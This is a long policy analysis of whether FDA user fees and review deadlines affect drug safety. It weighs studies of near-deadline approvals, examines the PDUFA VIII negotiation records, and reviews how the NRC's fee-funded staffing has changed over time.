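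A boxed warning, or black-box warning, goes on a drug's label when the drug carries a significant risk of serious or life-threatening harm. These warnings are more common than withdrawals (45 of the same 548 drugs acquired one) but harder to interpret. A new warning may mean that reviewers missed a danger, or that the agency is watching drugs on the market more closely. The Hospitalist reports that, in a later study of 748 drugs, half of all boxed warnings appeared after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, so a short study will miss many.

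Researchers must also decide whether to count strengthened warnings as well as new ones. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* identified 31 rare-disease drugs with serious safety changes after approval. Eight received their first boxed warning, while the other 23 had carried one since approval that the FDA later strengthened.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, also counted dosage forms, such as one strength of a pill, that companies had stopped selling. Doctors who notice side effects may prescribe a drug less, and the company may then drop a form of it. But companies often drop a form simply because few people want it, so this is the weakest of the three measures.

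A study's results can depend heavily on how it measures safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, from 2011 to 2020. The agency later took some safety action on 36 of them, but only six got a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

A steady withdrawal rate does not prove that approval standards held steady. *How safe are new drugs?* found that the share of new drugs eventually withdrawn in Canada did not change across four five-year periods from 1990 to 2009. But reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If Canada had become better at detecting harm and still withdrew the same share of drugs, its reviews before approval might have become less strict.

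### Drugs approved just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Both groups were approved after 1992, so the industry was paying fees for the review of both. This is the study's main advantage over a comparison of the years before and after the fees began. It also means that the study measures an effect of deadlines and cannot by itself measure an effect of industry funding.

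The study appeared in March 2008, and the FDA soon objected that the study's data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published new figures that July. The table gives both sets of figures, taken from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A "safety problem" here means a boxed warning or a withdrawal.

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times | Implied odds ratio |
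|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected figures | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Odds of 15 to 85 are about 3.4 times odds of 5 to 95. The correction therefore removed much of the effect, but drugs approved near the deadline still had three times the rate of problems.

The corrected rates are based on small counts, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 11 of the 226 others. Six more warnings among the 226, and no more among the 88, would have put the difference on the borderline of statistical significance.

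Such an error was possible because the two sides disagreed about which drugs had received warnings. Carpenter admitted that the team had "omitted four or five" of them but said that the FDA had missed many too. In 2008 the FDA counted 19 new boxed warnings and 6 withdrawals among the 226 comparison drugs. The warnings alone come to 8.4 percent, well above Carpenter's corrected figure of 5 percent for warnings and withdrawals combined.

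CTV News reported that the drugs approved close to a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all later withdrawn. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter answered that the deadlines were "stand-ins for pressure" to approve. The agency did meet many deadlines in the late 1990s by refusing approval, but the drugs it approved in the last weeks before a deadline may still have received too little attention.

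### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter studied the question again with a different team and more data. They first estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, if it had not already done so. They used 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients, approved from 1950 to 2008, and adjusted for the size of the drug center's staff. For priority drugs under the fee program, the approval rate was 17.5 times the model's baseline in month six, the deadline, compared with 2.1 times in month four and 1.5 times in month eight.

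Standard drugs are a better test because their deadline fell from 12 months to 10 after 1997 while the payer stayed the same. The table shows the approval rate relative to the baseline.

| Deadline for standard drugs | Month 10 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (from 1993) | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months (after 1997) | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak moved with the deadline. In the later period, the rise in month 10 was statistically significant, but the drop after it was not. Carpenter and colleagues found no such peaks before the fees began, when the FDA faced no penalty for missing its legal time limit.

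The team then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Their model accounted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status and year of submission, the number of existing drugs for that disease, and the number of earlier approvals the company had won. The 95 percent ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved near the deadline | 95% range |
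|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first two results are statistically significant but very imprecise. Suppose a drug approved at another time has a 2.7 percent chance of withdrawal, the FDA's 2008 figure. An odds ratio of 6.9 raises that chance to 16 percent, with a range of 4 to 47 percent. The data support some increase in withdrawals but provide little information about its size.

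Carpenter's team suspected that the problems arose at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and may consult outside advisers. They found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If they are right, then with more time the FDA might have approved the same drugs, but with better warnings and doses. A later boxed warning would then reflect a poor original label more than a lenient approval decision.

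### The FDA economists' reply

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that its data contained clear errors and that it did not account for obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

A larger FDA team reached a similar conclusion using the agency's internal records. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, followed 219 drugs until July 2016. Thirty received boxed warnings after approval, and companies withdrew 11 for safety reasons. The timing of approval relative to the deadline predicted neither outcome. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to get a later boxed warning, and drugs that already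 had one at approval were about 3.9 times as likely to get another.

These differences matter because a dangerous drug may also be hard to review. Reviewers could approve the easy drugs early and need all the available time for the difficult ones, so drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. *FDA Officials* (Mezher 2017) reports the team's explanation that doctors accept more risk from priority drugs because those drugs treat more serious conditions. The 2012 study accounted for priority status and found similar effects on warnings and withdrawals for priority and standard drugs, but its model did not include whether a drug had a boxed warning from the start.

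The 2017 study covers only drugs that companies submitted on or after November 21, 1997, so it leaves out almost everything the FDA reviewed in the first five years of the program. Those years had an unusual number of withdrawals. The study can therefore show that deadlines were fairly harmless later, but not during the first program. With only 30 warnings and 11 withdrawals, it could also have missed a doubling of the odds.

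FDA economists have an interest in defending their employer, and Carpenter's team had an interest in defending its earlier result, so neither side's position settles the matter. It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines. The extra harm is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on a few dozen drugs and on disputed choices about how to count them.

### Before and after 1992

Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, compared drugs approved before and after the fee law. They followed drugs for up to 16 years and counted a new boxed warning or a withdrawal as a safety problem. The rate of safety problems rose by about a quarter, from 21.2 per 100 drugs before the law to 26.7 after it. They said they could not establish the cause.

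The main result depends on combining boxed warnings with withdrawals. Of the 748 drugs Frank and colleagues studied, 114 received boxed warnings and companies withdrew 32. The researchers combined the two outcomes because withdrawals alone were too rare to analyze, a problem that also limited earlier work by GAO and Berndt's team. The think tank NCPA objected that the two outcomes have opposite implications, since a warning keeps a useful drug on sale. The objection is partly fair, but a warning that arrives years late is still a failure for patients who had already taken the drug.

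A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the fee law's effects from those of other changes over the same period. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, and doctors and companies may have reported more side effects. A 2007 law gave the agency new powers to order safety studies and label changes, which could have led to earlier warnings. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* provides some evidence against that last explanation. It describes a review of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the overall time to a drug's first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier.

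Wolfe (2014) gave more detail on the withdrawals in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* Wolfe was one of Frank's co-authors and worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The FDA's reviews of drugs that were later withdrawn had taken about three years on average before the fee law and about one year after it. This difference proves little, because reviews of safe drugs had also become shorter.

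By Wolfe's figures, companies eventually withdrew 8 of the 39 new drugs approved in 1997, the most for any approval year from 1975 to 2009. That year's approvals made up about 5 percent of the drugs in the study but a quarter of the withdrawals. Arguably, none of the eight was a breakthrough.

Congress first renewed the fees in 1997, so the cluster fits the theory that the FDA becomes more accommodating as the fees near expiry. But the theory also predicts similar clusters at later renewals, and neither 2002 nor 2007 produced as many withdrawals. A heavy workload could also explain the cluster, because the FDA approved 92 new drugs in 1996 and 1997, more than in any other two-year period in the study. A tax-funded agency that had to decide on as many drugs in as little time might have made the same mistakes.

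Wolfe thought that industry funding probably affected approvals, but conceded that the study could not link the funding itself to the extra harm. Wolfe also blamed laws that accompanied the fees, including one that let the FDA ask for more studies after approval when a safety question remained open. Congress could have made that change without charging companies fees.

### Faster review and its benefits

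Olson, the economist who studied review times, found in work published in 2008 that drugs the FDA had reviewed faster tended to have more reports of serious adverse reactions. This comes closer to the question than comparing drugs approved before and after 1992, because reviews varied in length within both periods. But the FDA reviews drugs for very sick patients faster, and these patients are more likely to suffer a serious reaction whatever drug they take. A review can also be short because the agency has more staff, a deadline is near, or the application is simple, and an association with speed cannot separate these causes.

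Even a real increase in harm might be worth accepting, since delaying a good drug also harms patients. Philipson and colleagues developed their 2005 estimates of life-years gained and lost into a cost-benefit study published in 2008. They compared the whole fee program with no program. They credited the fees with benefits that the same amount of tax money might have bought, and did not examine whether a slightly later deadline would have been better.

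A rough calculation suggests what such a change might cost. Suppose the FDA had taken one more month over each drug it approved near a deadline. These were 88 of the 314 drugs in the 2008 study, or 28 percent. Berndt's team estimated that fees had shortened reviews by about 6.2 months by 2002. If every drug is equally valuable and each month of earlier access is worth the same, the extra month would give up

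0.28 × (1 ÷ 6.2) ≈ 4.5 percent

of the benefit, or 8,000 to 14,000 life-years on the 2005 estimates. The delay would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than that, which is possible but unproven. The benefits of fees therefore do not show that the deadlines were in the right place.

### Surges that no fee law requires

The FDA also hurries at times that fee deadlines do not explain. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea since 1980. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

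None of these dates comes from a fee agreement. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so a rush to improve its annual figures should come then. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break. Some of the foreign agencies also charge companies fees, so the international comparison does not rule out the influence of fees. The holiday pattern is better evidence against that influence, because the source of an agency's money does not change in the week before Thanksgiving.

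Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The American estimate falls just short of statistical significance once the comparison is limited to drugs for the same disease in the same year, while the European estimate is significant. The December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December.

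Cohen and colleagues tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not appear to time risky applications to come due in December. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the American results held when the researchers accounted for the size of each drug's market.

They also estimated the deaths involved. In the United States and the European Union, agencies approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 reports. About 7.6 percent of American reports involved a death. If December drugs have 20 percent more reports, the excess is

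77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year.

Other assumptions raised the figure to as much as 9,000. These numbers are much less certain than the surge, because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and nobody has confirmed that the drug caused each death. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out patients who benefited from getting the drug sooner.

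### Separating the deadline, the money and the payer

A tax-funded agency with a firm deadline could produce the same pattern as the FDA. In a hypothetical case, four drugs need 7, 9, 11 and 13 months of review, and the deadline is 10 months. The agency finishes the first two reviews on time and cuts the other two short, so it approves the drugs in months 7, 9, 10 and 10. Three of the four approvals fall in the last two months before the deadline, and two of those three drugs got less review than they needed, regardless of who pays the reviewers. Cohen and colleagues cite research that found similar surges in court decisions and in federal agencies' spending, neither of which depends on fees from a regulated industry.

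More money could reduce the harm if it lets two reviewers work on a drug at once, cutting the 13-month review to 8 months. Who pays could also matter. Companies might win a shorter deadline than the public would have chosen, or their fees might make a missed deadline more costly for the agency. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the deadlines pressured the FDA because missing them put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. But Congress could also threaten to withhold tax money if the agency missed its deadlines.

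To tell the three causes apart, researchers would need one to change while the others stayed the same.

| Cause | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The deadline moves, with the same staff and payer | Later safety problems move to drugs approved just before the new date |
| Money | Reviewers get more hours per drug, with the same deadline and payer | Drugs approved near the deadline have fewer problems than before |
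| Payer | Taxes replace fees, with the same budget and deadline | Safety problems fall, or the agency refuses more weak applications |

Researchers could make the first comparison with existing records. The deadline for standard drugs moved after 1997, and in the spring of 2008 the FDA began to adhere less strictly to its deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues showed that approvals moved with the deadline for standard drugs, but they did not test separately whether safety problems moved too. If deadlines cause harm, problems should have been more common among drugs approved in months 11 and 12 before the deadline moved, and in months 9 and 10 afterward.

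For the second comparison, researchers would need to know how many hours reviewers spent on each drug. The 2012 study accounted for staff numbers in its analysis of approval timing but not in its analysis of safety. It also covered only approved drugs, and Cohen and colleagues likewise had no dates for rejections. Without those dates, researchers cannot tell whether an approaching deadline makes reviewers more likely to approve a drug or just more likely to reach a decision, whether approval or rejection.

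The United States has never run the third comparison. Many applicants are exempt from the application fee but face the same deadlines, so comparing their drugs with those of paying applicants would be a partial substitute. If near-deadline approvals caused more harm only among drugs whose makers had paid, that would suggest favoritism toward individual payers. Most exempt drugs treat rare diseases, and researchers would have to account for that difference. The comparison would also miss any influence exerted through the renewal of the whole program.

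## Negotiating records: who set the FDA's priorities

Studies that compare one drug with another cannot detect influence over the terms of the whole fee program. The FDA and the drug industry negotiate those terms every five years, and the agency publishes minutes of the talks. In the latest round, companies won a smaller bill, tighter limits on how the FDA spends their money, and a say in how outside assessors will judge the agency. The FDA refused several of their other demands and won some of its own, including two that served the Trump administration's "America First" agenda.

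### The five-year cycle

The law requires the FDA to begin each round by publishing a notice asking for the public's views and holding a public meeting to hear them, as the FDA (2020) explained when it opened the previous round. The FDA then negotiates the commitment letter with the industry in private. The current round, PDUFA VIII, covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The dates below come from the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* web page, the minutes, and a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

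| Step | Date in the current round |
|---|---|
| Opening public meeting | July 14, 2025 |
| Closed talks with industry | November 4, 2025, to May 15, 2026 |
| Separate meetings with patient and consumer groups | Seven, from November 7, 2025, to May 20, 2026 |
| Approval by both sides, the health department and the White House budget office | After May 15, 2026 |
| Proposed commitment letter | August 2026 |
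| Public meeting and comment period | September 16 and until October 16, 2026 |
| Final package goes to Congress | Due January 15, 2027 |
| Congress passes a new law | Needed by September 30, 2027 |

The main industry negotiators came from the trade associations Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), and from member companies such as Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen. They met FDA officials in a steering committee and in subgroups on reviews, safety, manufacturing, finance and nonprescription drugs. The two sides wrote the letter together. On March 24, 2026, for example, the FDA and the companies went through draft sections on drug review and settled much of the wording (FDA, 2026). That day the FDA also told the finance subgroup that it was drafting changes to the fee law and would send the text to the industry.

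Patient and consumer groups had much less access. By January 9, 2026, the FDA had listed 57 sessions with industry and three with these groups. This count exaggerates the gap, because several industry subgroups often met on the same day and all 57 sessions took place on 19 days. More importantly, the companies could reject wording or trade one demand for another, while the other groups could only comment. The FDA then summarized their comments for the industry. At a steering committee meeting on December 18, for instance, the FDA (2025) reported that some participants feared new research methods would replace randomized trials.

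Many of these groups also have links to drug companies. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) examined the minutes of 22 such meetings from three earlier rounds. In the last of those rounds, 45 of 54 attendees (83 percent) had ties to the industry. The study counted any financial, leadership or collaborative relationship as a tie, so it treats a group with one small grant like a group that depends on drug companies. The most common topic was regulatory flexibility, which came up at 18 of the 22 meetings. Patients with serious diseases may want flexibility for their own reasons, but groups with industry ties are a weak check on the industry. Three of the five researchers attended a consultation in the current round, so they are also participants in this debate.

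In early December 2026 the letter was still a proposal. The comment period had closed, and the FDA had about six weeks left to send its package to Congress. Congress decides the final language (Holland & Knight, 2026), so it can change the terms.

### The expiry date as leverage

Unlike most laws, the FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires unless Congress renews it. The fees pay for about three quarters of the agency's drug reviews, so officials need a deal that can pass on time, and a deal the industry opposes is less likely to do so. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, suggest that the FDA's dependence on the fees, the urgency of each renewal, and the industry's required part in the talks may give the industry an advantage.

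The urgency is real, since the last renewal came on September 30, 2022, the final day of the old program, according to Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. But companies also need the fees, and the government's negotiators had less to fear from an industry walkout if their superiors disliked the fees anyway. Hayes (2025), in *Yale experts urge reforming*, reported that Robert F. Kennedy, the health secretary, had spoken out against user fees and that Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wanted lower ones.

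Some of the policy in a fee law comes from members of Congress rather than the FDA or the industry. The deadline makes a fee bill almost certain to pass, so members try to add their own proposals to it. People in Washington call the result a "Christmas Tree", according to the Pink Sheet's *Trimming The Tree*. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, published a report on modernizing the FDA. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) treats the report as a sign of what Congress may take up alongside the fees.

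### What earlier renewals changed

Mitchell and colleagues read every earlier renewal bill, and all the public comments and minutes from the talks for the 2022 renewal, to identify provisions that affected the FDA's powers and procedures. The provisions went well beyond fees and covered the evidence required for approval, faster routes to approval, what companies may tell doctors about their drugs, and when generic drugs can enter the market. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that most of the changes had favored industry, by lowering regulatory standards, shortening approval times or giving companies a larger part in FDA decisions.

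These three effects are very different for patients.

| Change | What companies gain | What patients may gain | What patients may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter approval times | Earlier sales | Earlier treatment | Safety, if reviewers rush |
| More contact with reviewers | Fewer wasted trials | Better-designed trials | Reviewers' independence |
| Lower standards of evidence | Cheaper trials and more approvals | Earlier access to drugs that work | Protection from drugs that do not |

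Faster review by a larger staff can happen without capture. Lower standards of evidence are much more likely to be a sign of it, but a critic would still have to show that patients lost more from bad drugs than they gained from early access to good ones.

A count of provisions also gives a minor change the same weight as a major one. Suppose a law contains nine provisions that simplify meetings and one that lets the FDA order safety studies. Nine tenths of its provisions favor industry, but the one on safety studies might matter more to patients than all the others. The 2007 renewal law did give the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes, so the expiry date has sometimes worked against the companies.

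The study is strong evidence that fee renewals included many policies that companies liked, but weaker evidence that the fees were the reason, because companies could have lobbied for the same policies in other bills. Researchers could test this by comparing fee renewals with drug laws Congress passed at other times. If both favor industry equally often, the renewal cycle may add little to the industry's ordinary influence.

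### The bargain over money

At the first finance session, on November 4, 2025, the FDA noted that many measures of its workload had grown faster than its staff over the last three rounds. The companies said they were worried about the program's growth. The table shows each side's position on the main questions and what they had agreed by the end of the talks.

| Question | Industry | FDA | Proposed agreement |
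|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly increase for inflation | Cap it | No cap | No cap |
| Yearly increase for extra workload | Abolish it | Keep it, with a limit | Keep it, with limits |
| Largest reserve allowed, now 14 weeks of costs | 11 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Fees for posts the FDA has not filled | Adjust fees to actual staffing | Keep fees predictable | Predictable fees, with money reserved for staff |

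At a session on February 17, 2026, the FDA resisted a cap on the inflation adjustment. It argued that the adjustment covers cost increases the agency has already paid, so a cap would cut its funding. The FDA would discuss a cap only if the two sides also discussed which parts of the program to give up.

The reserved money was the most original part of the deal. The companies had first proposed recalculating the program's funding each year from its actual staff numbers. The FDA objected that it could not manage a program with such unpredictable income. Under the compromise, the FDA compares its payroll with a target based on fiscal 2025, adjusted for inflation and for staff it has dismissed. If it spends less than the target, it must reserve the difference for hiring and keeping drug review staff.

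Suppose the target is $950 million and the FDA spends only $900 million because it cannot fill its posts. It sets aside the remaining $50 million, which counts toward the reserve. If the reserve then stands at $340 million and the legal maximum is $320 million, the next year's fees fall by $20 million, so the companies get back some of the money they paid for reviewers the FDA did not hire.

In this case the companies paying the fees pushed for more reviewers, which could also help patients. They insisted on tighter controls after learning that the FDA had spent fees on severance for laid-off staff. The set-aside limits what the agency can do with unspent payroll money, but it cannot make an administration hire anyone. It would not have prevented the layoffs of 2025, which happened while the FDA had money to pay its staff.

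The companies were more successful in limiting growth. The proposal cuts the program's base revenue by $56.0 million for administrative savings and adds $7.8 million for new posts. After rounding, the net cut is $48.3 million, or about 3 percent of the revenue target for fiscal 2025. At that year's cost of $380,675 per post, the new money would pay for

$7.8 million ÷ $380,675 ≈ 20 posts,

compared with 352 in the previous agreement. The FDA would also move existing staff and money to new tasks. At a consultation on April 20, some patient and consumer representatives told the FDA (2026) that they doubted it had the capacity for everything it was promising. If they are right, the companies' wish for a smaller bill will have reduced the regulatory capacity that fees are supposed to provide.

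### Reviews and deadlines

In the negotiations over drug reviews, the companies first asked for clearer communication, better access to meetings, and nine changes meant to help more applications succeed in the first round. The FDA (2025) minutes of that session record no request for weaker evidence requirements, but minutes are short summaries, and a request that sounds procedural can affect standards.

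The FDA and the companies disagreed, for example, about real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as medical records rather than conventional trials. The FDA wanted to keep a pilot program for it, with slightly different entry rules, while the companies wanted the agency to apply the lessons of its pilots in ordinary reviews. The companies largely got what they wanted. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA would end the separate pilot and discuss such evidence at its regular meetings with companies. This would make the evidence easier to propose, but reviewers could still reject it. The FDA would report on these submissions each year, so outsiders could check whether the agency began to accept weaker studies.

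*PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the review deadlines for new drugs stay the same. The deadlines for reviewing changes to how a company makes an approved drug also stay the same, although the FDA proposed a three-month deadline for some changes that would relieve shortages or respond to emergencies, and an eight-month one for certain changes that required a foreign inspection. The industry told the FDA that it saw too little benefit over the existing arrangement to agree. This is one of the clearest signs in the minutes of the payers' power, because the FDA wanted more time for some of its work and the companies could block the change by withholding their agreement, without having to threaten the fees.

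The FDA did gain some flexibility over new drugs. Problems at a factory can lead it to refuse an application even when the drug works. Under the proposal, FDA staff would tell a company after an inspection if the findings might block approval. The company could then ask for a meeting to show how it was fixing the problems, and the FDA could move the goal date back once, by three months. Companies had warned the FDA that a possible delay might discourage them from taking part.

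The new extension could let a company fix its factory and win approval three months late, instead of being refused and applying again. It would also ease the deadline pressure on reviewers that Carpenter's team linked to later safety problems. But it applies only to problems found in factory inspections, so a reviewer could not use it to spend three more months studying a possible side effect.

### Who will judge the FDA

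The companies also agreed to pay for four assessments by outside contractors. One will examine the first round of drug reviews, with a final report due by March 31, 2032. Another will look for savings across the program by March 31, 2029, and the FDA will then decide whether to lower its fees from fiscal 2030. The other two will cover meetings with companies and the new process for factories.

The industry wanted to strengthen the savings study by making the FDA lose its workload increase for a year if it rejected a recommendation from the contractor to lower fees. The FDA refused to tie its funding to such an untested procedure. Instead, it offered to reserve more money for staff by basing the payroll target on 2025 rather than 2024, and the companies accepted.

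The assessment of drug reviews could push the agency toward leniency. The contractor is to recommend ways to reduce refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, and the industry proposed revisions to the assessment's goals and outcomes during the drafting. Refusals could fall because companies submit better applications or because reviewers accept worse ones, and the contractor could tell which only by reading the evidence in the applications. Arnold & Porter's summary refers to "avoidable" refusals, which is a better target but depends on who decides what was avoidable.

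At the April consultation, participants complained that the agreement had no measures of public health, such as whether fees were producing safer drugs. Several also objected that independent researchers could not attend planned meetings between the FDA and companies about the Sentinel safety system. The FDA would replace its yearly public meetings on the program's finances with technical meetings with industry, citing the effort involved and low attendance. It would publish minutes of the new meetings, but outsiders would lose the chance to ask questions.

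### What the administration wanted

Some of the most contentious proposals came from the government. The FDA wanted companies to run more of their first trials in humans in the United States. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), an earlier version of its proposal would have imposed a $10 million penalty for running these trials overseas. On February 12, 2026, the FDA (2026) presented a revised plan with a lower application fee for companies that ran them in the United States. The companies asked whether such a large difference in fees amounted to a tax.

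Two weeks later they told the FDA that charging some applicants three times as much as others would be "excessively punitive" (FDA, 2026). They offered a half-price fee instead, and the proposed agreement adopts it for applications that include data from at least one early-stage US trial that began after October 1, 2027.

BioCentury describes the result as a move from punishment to reward, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. As with the existing fee waivers, a discount for one company can raise the price for others. Suppose application fees must raise $300 million from 60 applications, which makes the fee $5 million. If 20 of them qualify for half price, the FDA has the equivalent of 50 full fees, and the full fee rises to

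$300 million ÷ (40 + 20 × 0.5) = $6 million.

Companies with domestic trials pay $3 million, and the others pay $1 million more than before. The effect will probably be small at first, because few drugs that enter human trials after October 2027 will be ready for an application within the five years.

The FDA also wanted to close a loophole that lets a company win approval of a drug for a rare disease without paying an application fee, then later add a common disease to the label. It first asked for a full application fee when the common disease is added. The companies argued that this would discourage research into wider uses of a drug, and the two sides settled on half the fee. The FDA also proposed limiting the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States, and the final proposal includes that limit.

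The industry could not reopen every subject. When companies asked for regulatory changes to attract early trials, the FDA (2026) ruled them out of scope. Overall, the record looks like bargaining between two parties that both need a deal. Carpenter and Moss's test requires proof of deliberate industry action, which accusers usually struggle to provide but which is easy to document here. A shift away from the public interest is harder to show. The best candidates for evidence of one are the restrained growth in staff, the unchanged manufacturing deadlines and the choice of what to measure.

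### Critics, defenders and reforms

In *PDUFA at a Glance* (2026), BIO defends the program by arguing that fees support a drug's review, not its approval. This is correct for any single application, since the FDA keeps the fee when it refuses a drug, but it does not address critics' concerns about the terms of the whole program. PhRMA's president, Stephen Ubl, said the new agreement would reduce "unnecessary review delays" and make the program more accountable. The think tank ITIF, in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), saw a greater danger in budget cuts that could force the FDA to return fees.

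Public Citizen is more concerned about close contact between reviewers and companies. Abrams, a researcher there, asked the FDA to separate the scientists who do the final review from the staff who advise companies before they apply. Someone who helped design a trial may be reluctant to call it inadequate later. But with separate staff, the final reviewers would need time to learn what the advisers already knew, and the proposed agreement adds few staff.

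Other critics would keep the fees but change how they are negotiated. In a 2025 article that Hayes summarized, Ziaks and colleagues at Yale proposed that the FDA include public representatives in the negotiations and publish its replies to comments on the draft letter. They conceded that openness might cause delays, but pointed out that closed talks had run late too. Taking part would let patients' representatives object before the FDA and industry settled the wording. Many of the groups that represent patients have industry ties, so including them would do more good if the FDA also recruited groups without such ties, as Ziaks and colleagues suggested in their later study.

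*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues for using the commitment letter to change the FDA's priorities as long as Congress is unwilling to fund the agency entirely from taxes. For example, the FDA could promise to check whether companies finish the safety studies they owe after approval, with a deadline as firm as those for reviews. The industry would have to agree to this promise under the present process, or Congress would have to impose it.

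Congress could go further and make the fees permanent, as Zelenay proposed in 2005. Then, if the FDA and the companies failed to agree, the FDA would still collect its fees, and companies that wanted lower fees would have to persuade Congress to act. The NRC's fees are already permanent. But Congress would lose a regular occasion to correct the program. It used past renewals, for example, to let the FDA spend fees on drug safety. Congress could keep that occasion by making only the fees permanent and letting the performance goals expire every five years. The FDA could then hold out for a longer deadline without putting its reviewers' salaries at risk.

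## The nuclear record: budgets, staffing and political pressure

The NRC's fees are permanent, so it avoids the negotiations that the FDA goes through every five years, but they have not kept its staffing stable. The agency grew by more than a third between 1998 and 2010, shrank almost to its 1998 size by 2020, and lost more staff in 2025. Licensees must pay their fees, but Congress can cut the NRC's budget, and the president can encourage its staff to leave and press it to change what it charges.

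### Staff and budget since the 1990s

Staff numbers have not followed the share of the budget that fees must cover.

| Date | Staff | Required fee recovery, before exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 2,934 | About 100% |
| Fiscal 2010 | 3,976 | About 90% |
| Fiscal 2015, projected | 3,677 | About 90% |
| End of 2016 | 3,481 | About 90% |
| Fiscal 2020, requested | 2,999 | About 90% |

Full fee recovery did not protect the NRC from budget cuts in the 1990s. Adjusted for inflation, its 1998 budget was the smallest in its 23-year history, according to its testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues* (1998). The research budget had fallen by about 80 percent in 17 years, a decline that began well before fees covered the agency's whole budget.

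In the 2000s the NRC expected a wave of applications for new reactors. Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds to prepare for them, according to a report from the Innovation Reform Project (2026), but the expected revival of nuclear building did not happen. Staff numbers peaked in 2010.

The NRC began to plan for a smaller workforce in June 2014, under a program called Project Aim. Its staff told the commissioners in February 2015 that work on new reactors would fall the most, according to an NRC transcript. The plan's suggested workforce for 2020 was about 3,400 employees, according to an announcement reprinted by CBRNE Central. McCree (2016), in *Progress Toward a Right-Sized, Agile Nuclear Regulator*, announced cuts of $49 million and 185 staff-years over two years. By the end of 2016 the NRC had 3,481 employees, below its goal of 3,552 for that date, RadWaste Monitor reported.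 When it asked Congress to fund 2,999 employees for fiscal 2020, it had cut its budget by more than $130 million since 2014, according to RadWaste Monitor.

The forecast of less work on new reactors can explain the first few hundred lost posts. It cannot explain why the 2020 request was 400 posts below the plan's figure, though the closure of several reactors in those years may be part of the reason. Licensees' complaints may also have contributed. The NRC's *Project Aim 2020* (2015), a status report, lists a study of fee revenue, a meeting with industry about the fee rule, and work to help licensees understand how the agency calculates their fees. These tasks show that the NRC was responding to licensees, but not that licensees decided how many people it employed.

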